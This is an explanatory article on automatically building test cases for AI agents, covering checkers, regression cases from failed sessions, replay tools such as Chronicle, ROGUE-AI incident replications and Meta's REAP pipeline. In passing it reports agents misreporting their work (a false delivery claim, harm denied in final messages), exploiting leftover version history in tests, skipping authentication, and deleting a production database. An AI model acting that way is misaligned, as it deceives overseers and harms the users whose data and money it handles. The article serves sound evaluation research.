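# Automatic generation of evaluation cases for AI agents

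## What is an evaluation case, and why generate cases automatically?

Automatic generation of evaluation cases is the use of software, most often a language model, to produce tests for AI agents. Similar methods were first used to test ordinary software. *Exploring the Combination of Test Generation and Test Amplification for Regression Testing* (2026) describes test generators that derive cases from source code, specifications or the behaviour of a running program. These generators spare programmers from writing tests by hand, which is impractical when releases are frequent. Generating tests for agents brings an extra difficulty, because although a language model can write a thousand plausible tests overnight, some of them will include the wrong answer.

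An agent is a language model together with the software that runs it. It acts over several steps using tools such as a web browser, a database query or a command line. It runs in a loop and decides for itself how to accomplish its task, according to the glossary in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union. The software, called a harness or scaffold, manages the model's context and ends the run, so a test always measures the model and harness together. One run of an agent on a case is called a rollout. The record of a rollout, called a trace, contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and final state.

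An evaluation case is one test. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) defines it as (E, x, g, π*). The environment E consists of the files, databases and tools the agent works with, in a fixed starting state. The instruction x sets the task. The checker g takes the trace z of a rollout and returns g(z) = 1 for success or 0 for failure. It can be a program or a judge model, which is a second language model that grades the rollout. The reference solution π* is a known way to complete the task, and the checker should accept it.

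Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 hand-made command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a folder containing an instruction, a specification of the environment, a test script and a script that solves the task. Generated cases sometimes lack the solution script. Pi and colleagues omit it from theirs because they consider correct solutions too difficult to produce without human verification.

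### A refund, written out as a case

Take a hypothetical online shop that lets an agent answer its customers. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and that she wants her 40 dollars back. The agent finds the order, agrees that she is owed a refund, and refunds 4,417 dollars. The order number has ended up in the amount field. As a case, the incident looks like this:

- Environment: a copy of the shop's database, in which order 4417 holds a lamp for 40 dollars and a bookcase for 150, delivered nine days ago and paid for by card; a policy that allows a full refund on damaged goods for 30 days; and three tools, which look up an order, show the policy, and issue a refund for a given order number and amount.
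- Instruction: "The lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. I'd like my 40 dollars back."
- Checker: a program that compares the database before and after the run. The run passes if there is exactly one new refund, on order 4417, for 40.00 dollars, to the card that paid, and no other order or refund has changed.
- Reference solution: look up order 4417, read the policy, issue a refund with order number 4417 and amount 40.00, and tell the customer.

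The refund tool in the test has to accept 4,417 dollars on a 190-dollar order, because the real one did. If the test tool refused such amounts, the agent could not repeat the mistake and would pass without having improved. The checker inspects the database because that is where the refund is recorded. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) takes the same approach to customer-service agents, comparing the database at the end of a simulated conversation with an annotated goal state.

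### Why this is harder than writing a question with an answer

A language model on its own can be tested with a question and a reference answer. Huang and colleagues point out that testing an agent also requires a working environment, a task that can be solved in it, and a checker that evaluates the required outcome. A defect in any of these can be mistaken for the agent's failure or success.

Much of the difficulty arises because agents' actions change state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that can end its run with the words "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation. Changes also carry over from one run to the next unless every run starts from a clean copy. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier runs.

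An agent can often complete a task correctly in several ways. The refund agent, for example, may read the policy before or after the order. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced and not the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that nobody planned for. The outcome itself may also be unexpected. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and failed the case as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. But a correct final answer may mask flawed reasoning, so *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need the whole trace. How strictly to check the path depends on the task. For a refund, the order of the look-ups hardly matters, but a checker should catch an agent that reads another customer's records on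 the way.

Finally, the same agent may pass a case today and fail it tomorrow. If p is the chance of success in a single run and the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed is pᵏ (written pass^k), and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ (pass@k). An agent with p = 0.75 succeeds in all three of three runs about 42% of the time and in at least one about 98% of the time. A shop whose agent pays out refunds cares about pass^k, because it needs the agent to succeed every time.

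### When the checker is wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes a run that did not do the task. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), a generated task required an agent to deliver some audio clips through an authorised route and report the delivery status accurately. In two rollouts, the agent tried to deliver the clips too early and the tool rejected the attempt. The agent then apologised for the error in one rollout but falsely claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. In both, it later obtained permission and completed the delivery. The checker gave both rollouts full reward because it inspected only the final state and did not check whether the agent had reported the status accurately.

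A false rejection is the opposite error, in which the checker fails a run that did the task correctly. Anthropic found one in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. Rigid grading penalised the answer "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…".

A checker for the refund case can be too lenient or too strict. If it looks only for a processed refund on order 4417, it will accept the run that refunded 4,417 dollars. Anthropic's illustrative refund test includes a similar status check and also caps the amount at 100 dollars, which would reject a 4,417-dollar refund but accept a 90-dollar one. The checker written out above rejects a run that issues two 20-dollar refunds, and whether it should depends on how the shop keeps its books.

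Software testing offers two devices for finding such holes. One is the mutant, a copy of correct code with a small deliberate fault. The programmer runs the tests on the mutant, and if they still pass, they cannot detect that fault. Mutants can also test a checker. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service cases, alters each expected field, label, protected record and required or forbidden action in turn, and requires the evaluator to reject every altered version. For the refund, the mutants would include a refund of 4,417 dollars, a refund of 40 dollars on order 4471, and no refund at all.

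The other device is the fail-to-pass test, which fails before the correct change to a program and passes after it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, made it a standard checker for coding agents. Each of its problems comes from a resolved issue in a public Python project, and the agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent's change must make the failing tests pass, and a second set of tests, which pass both before and after the fix, checks that the change hasn't broken other behaviour. A test can also fail because the code does not build, which is not evidence of the bug, so *OriGent* (2026), which builds hardware-engineering tasks, accepts a failure only if it comes from a designated check on behaviour rather than from a build error or a timeout.

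### Regression cases, capability cases and gold data

Cases serve two purposes, and the same pass rate means different things for each. A regression case checks whether a failure that the developers once fixed has returned. The agent should pass it nearly always, so a drop in the score is a warning. A capability case distinguishes better agents from worse ones, and Anthropic recommends starting with tasks on which the agent still struggles. Once an agent passes a capability case reliably, the case can move into the regression suite. The 40-dollar refund is a regression case from the start. A capability case from the same shop might involve a part-used voucher, a late return and two policy documents that disagree.

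"Nearly always" is a demanding standard when an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose an agent passes each of 100 regression cases 98% of the time, independently. The chance of at least one failure in a run of the full suite is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most failures would then be due to random variation, so developers repeat runs before they blame the latest change. This is also why a few faulty cases do so much harm in a regression suite.

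Gold data are cases whose expected outcomes people trust enough to treat any disagreement as the agent's error. Few cases earn that much trust automatically. A gold case must be solvable in its environment, and its instruction must contain or lead to everything the checker requires. Anthropic's test is whether two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which places agents among simulated colleagues, sets five conditions that must hold before a failed check may count against the agent. Two of these are that the agent could have known what behaviour the check expected and that the run actually put it in the relevant situation. The paper reports that the first condition was often violated. For example, if a shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds but that rule appears nowhere in the environment, an agent that pays a 40-dollar refund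 at once has done nothing wrong.

Some of this is easy to automate. Huang and colleagues admit a case only if the reference solution passes (g(π*) = 1) and doing nothing fails (g(nop) = 0), and they add a review of the checker and the instructions. But *AGIBenchmark* (2026) notes that agreement between a scorer and its own reference solution establishes only internal consistency. If a language model misreads the refund policy, it may write the same mistake into both the reference solution and the checker, which will then agree. The grounds for trusting a case have to come from outside the generator, such as a fix that engineers shipped, a rule that the shop actually has, or a person who reviews the case.

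### Why not write the cases by hand?

The first problem with writing cases by hand, which is still the obvious way to get good ones, is the amount of expert work it takes. To make SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 existing problems and kept 500. Writing new cases also requires domain expertise and an environment for each case.

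The second problem is coverage, because people only test what they can imagine. Someone writing refund cases will think of expired return periods and angry customers, but probably not of an order number in the amount field. Anthropic therefore advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to look in the bug tracker and the support queue.

Cases also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish among the top models, because their scores are too close together. A saturated set can still serve as a regression suite, but someone has to write its replacement. When cases leak into training data, scores keep rising but no longer mean what they did. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of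 the problem statement for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Private cases leak less, but OpenAI calls having domain experts write them resource-intensive.

Generation helps with all four problems, though unevenly. It reduces the work of writing cases much more than the work of checking them. It can cover situations that no author thought of, if it draws on material the author didn't invent. It can quickly replace a set that is no longer useful, but a new case built from a public one may retain some of the old leakage.

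### Four sources of cases

Which parts of a case are based on something real depends on what the generator starts from. A production session supplies a real request and situation, but not the right answer. *ARE-bench* (2026), which takes its tasks from researchers' sessions with agents, does not use the original agent's output as an answer key, because later turns often show that the output fell short.

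A model can generate every part of an evaluation case from a specification. The pipeline in *CrossEnv* (2026) produces the initial data, reference actions, instruction and checking rules, and executes the actions to see their effects. Such pipelines usually start from a seed, which is the specification, example or existing case used to generate new cases. They often also use a taxonomy, an ordered list of categories, to spread the cases over a domain.

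Altering an existing case is a more conservative method. A perturbation is a controlled change whose effect on the right outcome is known. *BizAgentBench* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation to validate its checks. The first kind changes facts that decide whether an operation is valid, so the verdict has to match the new facts. For example, if the lamp arrived 40 days ago, the right refund is zero. The second kind is a harmless variation that should not change the verdict, so if the customer writes in capitals, the right refund is still 40 dollars.

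Red-team generation, the last of the four, automatically searches for inputs that make an agent fail or misbehave. It usually needs only a rule that the agent must not break, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, rather than a full answer key.

| Source | Instruction | Environment | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production sessions | Real: the user's own request | Real, as far as records allow a rebuild | Invented afterwards, by a person or a model |
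| Writing from a specification | Invented | Invented, sometimes around real documents or tools | Invented, or inherited from a seed's solution |
| Altering existing cases | Inherited, sometimes reworded | Inherited, sometimes with a known change | Inherited if the change is harmless, otherwise worked out anew |
| Red-team search | Invented, by trying many variants | Usually inherited from an existing test | Inherited from a standing rule |

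## How does a failed production session become a regression case?

Turning a failed production session into a regression case takes eight steps: detecting the failure, grouping it with similar ones, finding the point in the session that caused it, removing personal data, removing whatever isn't needed to reproduce the failure, freezing the state the agent saw, writing down the right outcome, and confirming that the case fails on the old agent and passes on the repaired one. Software can do much of this, but the right outcome is hard to produce automatically because a log doesn't record what should have happened.

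### Detecting the failure

User dissatisfaction is the easiest sign of a failed session to collect. *TRACE* (2026), a system for tracing agent failures to their causes, uses a language model to scan sessions for explicit signals, such as a thumbs-down or an abandoned session, and implicit ones, such as a repeated request. The implicit signals are weak. In the English data used in *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), users reported dissatisfaction at a rate of 17.8%. Models that read the users' messages scored at most 15 points above random guessing, which would also score 17.8%.

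Many users give no sign that a session has failed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Only 12% were plainly visible. Some of this is an artefact, since in 63% of the conversations the user wrote a single message and so had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations the invisible share is lower, but still 50%.

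Another approach is to check the agent against its own instructions. AgentPex, introduced in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), uses a language model to extract explicit rules from the system prompt and tool descriptions, then uses further model calls to score each trace against those rules. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 424 traces from τ²-bench. In 48 (83%) of the 58 runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect outcome score, it broke at least one procedural rule. Most of the 723 violations in Claude's traces were minor, with 449 consisting of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But AgentPex also found seven instances of o4-mini changing an account without first authenticating the customer.

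AgentPex is better at finding broken rules than failed tasks. All 13 of the flags that people checked by hand were real violations. Yet its score for output rules separates failed from successful runs with an AUC of only 0.680 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), and at one plausible threshold it flags 48% of the failures. Evaluating a trace costs about two cents and takes 139 seconds. Sharma and colleagues warn that a team running such a tool on every session will soon suffer from alert fatigue.

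A judge model can also read the trace and decide whether something went wrong. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that compresses each trace to a fixed length and makes a single judge call. On 73 failed runs from public data, the system reported a failure in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset. Rules that look for suspicious tool outputs found 57% of the failures in one dataset and 31% in the other. The test included no successful runs, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate. That rate matters a great deal in production, because if 2% of sessions fail and a judge wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, most of its flags are false.

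People still find failures that all of this misses. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one personal-assistant agent that its owner ran with 4,286 unit tests. Over eight weeks, a person reading the agent's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. In one failure, a logging bug put HTTP error messages where the model expected notes, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" while every test passed. Wu counted only incidents that had got past the automated checks, so the 70% doesn't show how people compare with tests in general.

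### Grouping failures

A single failure may be a fluke, and repeats of the same failure don't each need their own case. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) looks for patterns across a whole collection of traces. "Scout" agents read a sample and propose hypotheses, and "investigator" agents each test one hypothesis against every trace. The report includes only confirmed findings, each with a count and a list of supporting traces. In one example from a set of exam questions, 94 of 112 wrong answers that used Python came from code that implemented the wrong mathematics but ran without errors, so an error monitor would not have caught them.

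The evidence for its accuracy is mostly indirect. Software engineers who received one of its reports raised a spreadsheet agent's pass rate from 27% to 57.4%, while engineers with a report from a simpler multi-agent system reached 43.2% (six engineers per group, p = 0.016). On a harder set of professional tasks, the groups' pass rates were 20.5% and 18.4%, respectively, from a baseline of 19.4%. Twelve experts who rated individual findings without knowing their source gave the two systems similar scores, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, but agreed poorly with one another. The reports can help an engineer, but these studies don't establish how many of the findings are true. An analysis cost about $44 on average for two of the benchmarks and $174 for the one with the longest traces. Manglik and colleagues leave building evaluation sets to future work.

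A group of similar failures suggests that the agent has a systematic weakness but does not prove it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system for retraining small models, therefore probes the deployed model to confirm that each weakness is systematic, and ProbeAgent, a system by Huang and colleagues, turns explanations of failures into new executable tests.

### Finding the step that decided it

The next task is to find the step at which the session went wrong, and language models are unreliable at this when the trace is long. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted faulty steps in traces, and a model that read them named the right step or its neighbour 57.3% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how the model reads the trace. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) at Deepchecks, an evaluation company, gave GPT-5.4 whole traces. Of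 the steps it flagged, 29% in research tasks and 7% in coding tasks matched errors that human annotators had marked. In their own system, which judges each step separately, the same model reached 82% and 86%.

A trivial rule can also score well. Most failures in the collection behind *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) are omissions, in which the agent stops before the job is done, so a rule that always blames the last step is right most of the time without examining the session. The paper uses counterfactual replay to determine whether a step caused the failure, which means changing the step, running the session from there, and checking whether the outcome changes. VERSE has a tool for the same purpose.

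Wang, Ge and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably a model can choose a repair by rereading a trace. Suppose a failure has one of two possible causes, with prior probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and each needs a different repair. Let β₀ measure how similar the recorded evidence would be under the two causes, from 0 (the evidence identifies the cause) to 1 (the evidence is equally likely under both). However long the model studies the record, its chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least λ(1 − λ)β₀². If the causes are equally likely and β₀ = 0.8, that minimum is 16%. Reducing the chance of error below this minimum requires evidence from a new run.

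### Removing personal data

The trace of a real session contains names, addresses and account numbers, and a regression case may stay in a code repository for years. Deleting these details can ruin the case and still fail to protect the customer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on synthetic business workflows, some of which handled the wrong customer's records. Given the raw traces, a diagnostic program restored or kept the correct output in all 210 faulty runs. After pattern-based redaction, it did so in 140 and missed every fault that involved the wrong customer, because it could no longer compare the records with the request. A program that searched the redacted traces for known customers still identified the right one in 225 of 240 runs, because details such as an encoded email address remained.

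Two versions worked by preserving the comparison while removing the customer's identity. One replaced each customer with a pseudonym that stayed the same throughout a run. The other stated only the result of the comparison, for example that no record belonged to the customer in the request. Both kept all 210 successes, and the search program identified nobody. A second, independently written diagnostic program succeeded on all 42 faulty runs with pseudonyms and on 39 with comparison results. Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym rules for the same identifier formats that the search program looked for, so the finding that it identified nobody applies only to those formats. Until the researchers removed row counts, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could also identify 97 of 240 customers under every method.

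### Cutting the session and freezing its state

Much of a long session has nothing to do with the failure. Programmers can remove the irrelevant parts with delta debugging, an old technique that *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) credits to Zeller and Hildebrandt. The technique splits a failing input into parts, tries smaller versions, keeps any that still fail, and stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear. VERSE does much the same with traces and shrinks the median failed run from 129 steps to 8. The classical method assumes that the same input always gives the same result, but an agent's results can vary, so a step may look essential only because the run without it happened to go well.

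Simply rerunning the session seldom helps. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives several reasons. A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Tools read data that has changed since the original run, and retries and routing alter how often a step runs. In the refund example, the order now has a $4,417 refund, so a second run would start from a different state.

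*How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, a case report by Barton, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes testing an agent that investigates outages. The team first tried to rerun live investigations, but the systems kept changing and the monitoring data expired. It now stores each case as a root cause plus a snapshot of the signals available at the time. The first snapshots held only signals connected to the root cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. The team discarded many of these cases and rebuilt them with unrelated services and background errors, which lowered the pass rate by roughly 11% and the number of cases by 35%. Barton reports, without giving figures, that the results then predicted behaviour in production. If that experience is typical, developers should cut the agent's history heavily but keep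 the unrelated signals in its environment.

### Writing the outcome and testing the test

A generator that treats recorded behaviour as correct will turn any fault in the recording into the test's expected result. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured this for ordinary software. It injected 60,780 faults into 145 code changes and had language models write regression tests for the faulty code. The generated suites expected the faulty behaviour for 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, which was more often than they revealed the faults.

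The expected outcome has to come from outside the session log. Datadog starts from customers' feedback on an investigation. Its agent then drafts the full root cause, and people review the drafts that score low on confidence. Barton reports that this cut validation time per case by more than 95% in a week. However, the agent under test helps write the expected outcome it is graded against, so both may contain the same mistakes.

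As with a fail-to-pass test, the developer then runs the case on both the old agent and the repaired one. When the failure is intermittent, one run of each proves little. If the old agent makes the mistake in one run out of five, the developer needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. VERSE counts a task as fixed after two passes, but the old agent would pass both runs 64% of the time without any repair.

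Adding a check without first seeing it fail is risky. Wu found 67 checks that had passed for months while executing an empty piece of code. They were discovered when someone deliberately broke the system to test a new check and nothing failed.

### Chronicle: replaying part of a run

Chronicle, published in September 2026, turns a recorded incident into a test by replaying some of the run and executing the rest. The developer first marks the agent's boundaries, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In production, Chronicle removes secrets and then saves the input and output of every boundary crossing, along with details such as the model version. It numbers crossings separately for each boundary name, so a short run might consist of agent[1], place_order[1] and agent[2].

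In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. The run repeats exactly and needs no model calls, but it tests only the code between the boundaries. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses which crossings run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded outputs for the rest.

In one incident, the agent turned a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares into an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays agent[1]'s recorded output, so the same bad order reaches the trading tool. The tool and agent[2] then run live. The test fails with the old tool, which lets the sale through, and passes with a repaired tool that checks the order's value and blocks the sale.

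If a test serves every call from the record, as programmers often do with stubs (canned replies), the trading tool never runs. The stub returns the recorded sale whether or not the new tool would have blocked it. Chawla and Koul tried this on all six of their incidents, and the test failed the old code, the repaired code and a harmless edit alike, so it was useless for checking a repair.

The six incidents are a refund for an amount equal to the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, the share sale, an email sent to too wide an audience, a payout to a substituted account and a deleted production file. For all six, cut-point tests gave the right verdict on the old, repaired and harmlessly edited code. Chawla and Koul then made 192 mutants of the repaired tools, for example by changing > to ≥. The cut-point tests caught 51, and the tests that stubbed everything caught none.

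No test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 surviving mutants, because either the recorded input never ran the altered code or the change didn't affect the decision on that input. For example, a tool with a $100 refund limit refuses a recorded request for $4,417 whether it refuses amounts above $100 or amounts of $100 and more. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label, and none let the recorded unsafe action through. Of the 82 mutants that changed anything on the recorded input, the tests caught 51, or 62%.

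These results show little more than that the mechanism works. All six agents use simulated models with fixed replies, so the perfect repeatability that Chawla and Koul report over 20 replays is partly a result of the setup. They also wrote the incidents, guards and tests together. Each run has three steps, with none of the loops and retries that make real sessions hard to reproduce. Chronicle raises an error if a stubbed boundary is reached more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect a change in order, and unmarked calls run live without warning.

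Replaying a model's recorded bad decision in a test has a more basic limitation. The test can show that a tool now blocks the decision, but not whether changing the prompt or using a newer model would prevent it.

### ROGUE-AI: building tests from public reports

Outsiders rarely have a recording at all. They have a news story or a company's post-mortem. ROGUE-AI, which Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) present in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, builds tests from these and has current models face the decision afresh. It appeared in November 2026 and sets six criteria for a replication:

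1. The builders check the report against a primary source. They corrected 76 of 253 records and found two that their sources contradicted.
2. A current model makes the decision again, because rerunning the recorded commands would test only the commands.
3. A matched control removes the hazard that the report blames and changes nothing else.
4. Code decides from the final state whether harm occurred. Agents are poor witnesses: Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.
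5. An automated pipeline builds the test from the report, since new reports arrive every week.
6. The test runs offline and on any model, so that a vendor can repeat it before a release.

The control is the main advance over an ordinary regression case. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, and the report blames a database that development work shared with the live site. ROGUE-AI rebuilds this as a small repository with a bug to fix. The repository's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. For a model M, a hazard H and a harm h, the quantity of interest is

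τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

the difference in how often harm occurs when the experimenter puts the hazard in and takes it out. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

The 253 reports yielded 199 qualifying incidents, and a team of Claude, Gemini and GPT agents built 108 replications of 96 of them, at $3.28 each. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it. Wang, Alam and colleagues report that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm. That figure includes 57 of the 108 (53%) that worked on the five current models, 23 that worked only on older or weaker models, and 16 that worked after changes such as extra turns or a product detail missing from the first version.

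Twelve incidents never reproduced, mostly because the reports leave out what led up to the harmful step. Reports seldom give the model version, the system prompt or the earlier conversation, so the builder has to fill these gaps with neutral defaults, which makes any single replication uncertain. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the overall harm rates were close (11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33), but the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated for only 6 of the 11. The replications are therefore informative about current models as a set, but any one of them is weak evidence about the incident it came from.

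### The refund as a finished case

The same steps, applied to the refund of 4,417 dollars for a 40-dollar lamp, go like this:

1. Detect. A customer who receives 4,417 dollars may not complain. A rule that compares each refund with the payment flags the session at once.
2. Group. A search of other traces looks for refunds whose amount equals the order number. Small ones may have passed unnoticed.
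3. Find the step. The developer replays the session with the amount changed to 40. The refund comes out right, which points to the model call that filled in the amount.
4. Redact. Pseudonyms replace the name, address and card number throughout. If the order number has to change as well, it must change in the amount field too, or the evidence of the mix-up disappears.
5. Cut. The greeting and a question about delivery times go. The order look-up, the policy and the refund call stay, and so do the bookcase and the customer's other orders.
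6. Freeze. The test restores the database to the moment before the refund and sets the clock to nine days after delivery. With a running clock, the 30-day refund period would expire and the right answer would change.
7. Write the outcome. The policy and the payment record give 40 dollars, to the card that paid. The log gives 4,417.
8. Confirm. The developer runs the case on the old agent and on the repaired one.

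The last step depends on what the developer repaired, and the refund needs two cases. If the repair is a limit in the refund tool, a cut-point replay is suitable. The test replays the recorded model call for a 4,417-dollar refund, runs the new tool against a copy of the database, and passes if the tool rejects the call and no money moves. It uses few enough resources to run after every code change.

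If the repair is a new prompt or model, the test has to run the model again. The agent gets the customer's message and the old, permissive tool, and the checker tests whether it made a single refund of 40 dollars. The developer runs this case many times. A control in the style of ROGUE-AI would use an order number that can't be mistaken for an amount, such as LMP-QX. If the agent gets the amount wrong just as often in the control, the original order number wasn't the cause.

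### Neighbouring inputs and unnoticed failures

Both refund cases can pass while a similar fault remains. In Chronicle's version of the incident, the tool is repaired with a flat cap on refunds. Suppose the cap is 100 dollars and the next broken lamp is in order 58. An agent that still confuses the order number with the refund amount would refund 58 dollars for a 40-dollar lamp, and the cap would allow it. The recorded session doesn't test this because one recording exercises only one input, which is also why 110 of Chronicle's mutants were out of reach. Covering similar inputs requires more cases with other order numbers and amounts.

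Failures that nobody notices never enter the suite. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from happening again. In 12 cases, the earlier checks missed the incident because nobody had thought of that kind of problem. The longest silent failure in Wu's records lasted 60 days. These are one operator's judgements about his own system, but one would expect this pattern from tests written after the fact.

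The pass rate on a regression suite built from failed sessions doesn't estimate how often the agent fails in use, because every case comes from a past failure. Whether prompts taken from failures can predict real failure rates is a separate empirical question.

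## How are ordinary work sessions turned into test tasks?

Test cases built from failed sessions show whether an agent is repeating old mistakes. To learn how it does on everyday work, developers also need cases from successful sessions. The result the user accepted in such a session can serve as the reference solution, which a failed session lacks.

Coding agents offer the best material, since version control records the code before and after the work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a program to trace committed code back to the request that produced it. This provides the pairs of requests and solutions in its test suite, CursorBench, as Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. In other fields, a user's acceptance of the work is weaker evidence that it was done correctly, because a customer may be happy with a refund that is far too large.

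### REAP: real prompts and existing tests

Meta keeps its code in a monorepo, a single very large repository that many projects share. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe a pipeline that turns developers' sessions with one of the company's coding assistants into test tasks without manual labelling. It has six steps:

1. Match the prompt to the merged change. The assistant logs which of its code survives into the change that the developer commits. REAP pairs each conversation with its change and drops any change that came from more than one conversation. For this study, the researchers kept only conversations in which the developer wrote a single prompt.
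2. Back out the change. REAP reverses the change in the current code and leaves everything else as it is. Going back to an old version of the whole repository wouldn't work, because search services index the latest code and command-line tools expire, some of them after 30 days.
3. Retrieve candidate tests. A build service lists the existing tests that the changed files probably affect. REAP keeps those that passed when last run and that nobody has flagged as flaky, meaning that they pass or fail at random.
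4. Filter the prompts. REAP removes template messages, as well as prompts that name the merged change by its identifier, because an agent could use the identifier to look up the solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigns each prompt to one of 17 task types. Bug fixes and refactoring stay in, while requests to explain code or edit documentation drop out because tests can't judge them.
5. Filter the tests for relevance. An agent reads the source of each candidate test and looks for a real connection to the change, such as a call to a function that the change modifies. A similar name is not enough.
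6. Run the tests repeatedly. REAP runs each remaining test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are warm-ups, since early runs often fail while the build system is still setting up. The test counts as fail-to-pass if the third run fails and its log shows no known infrastructure error.

In practice the prompt filters run before steps 2 and 3, because they take little compute. The researchers also learned to check relevance before running any tests. An earlier version ran every candidate test once and filtered afterwards. Some of those tests had failed only because of timeouts or crashes, and they later passed for agents that had changed nothing, which inflated the scores. Checking relevance first also produced more tasks, 132 instead of 108.

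Only the third of the three runs in step 6 counts, and REAP doesn't run the test again with the change restored, relying instead on the test's last recorded pass. A flaky test that hasn't been flagged can therefore still get in if it happens to fail on the third run.

The pipeline produced the 132 tasks, a benchmark called Harvest, from tens of thousands of merged changes. The most common language is Hack, which Meta uses heavily but public benchmarks rarely include. The median change is 39 lines long, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test. Five models from early 2026 solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about one percentage point. Jha and colleagues advise against choosing a model based on a gap that small.

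Two of the researchers tested the filters against their own judgement. The task classifier agreed with their consensus on 87% of 100 prompts, and the relevance filter agreed with it on 86% of 50 pairs of a change and a test. Before discussing their answers, the two researchers had agreed with each other on 85% of the prompts and 70% of the pairs. The paper concludes that the classifiers perform at about human level.

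That comparison makes the classifiers look slightly better than they are. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the consensus must match one of their answers. If discussion changed only the disputed answers, each annotator matched the consensus on average for 92.5% of the prompts and 85% of the pairs. By that measure, the task classifier is somewhat worse than a person and the relevance filter is about as good. With only 50 pairs, the filter's true agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. Errors matter most when they let a bad test through, and the annotators rejected three of the 25 tests that the filter had marked relevant.

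### Renewing the set

REAP can no longer cleanly reverse the change behind a Harvest task once other developers have edited the same lines, so the task drops out of the set. Jha and colleagues therefore use rolling renewal, in which the pipeline regularly builds a new set from recent sessions. This also protects against leakage, because the new tasks are more recent than the models' training data.

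Meta's researchers automated the checks because they would otherwise have to repeat the manual screening every time they renewed the tasks. OpenAI used 90 engineers to screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified. This argument is convincing for the tens of thousands of candidates but weaker for the 132 tasks that survive, since the researchers read all 132 prompts anyway to describe their style.

Cursor refreshes its own suite, CursorBench, every few months. It draws many tasks from private code, but keeping code private does not reliably keep it out of training data. Cursor reports that an earlier snapshot of its codebase was accidentally used to train Grok 4.5, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

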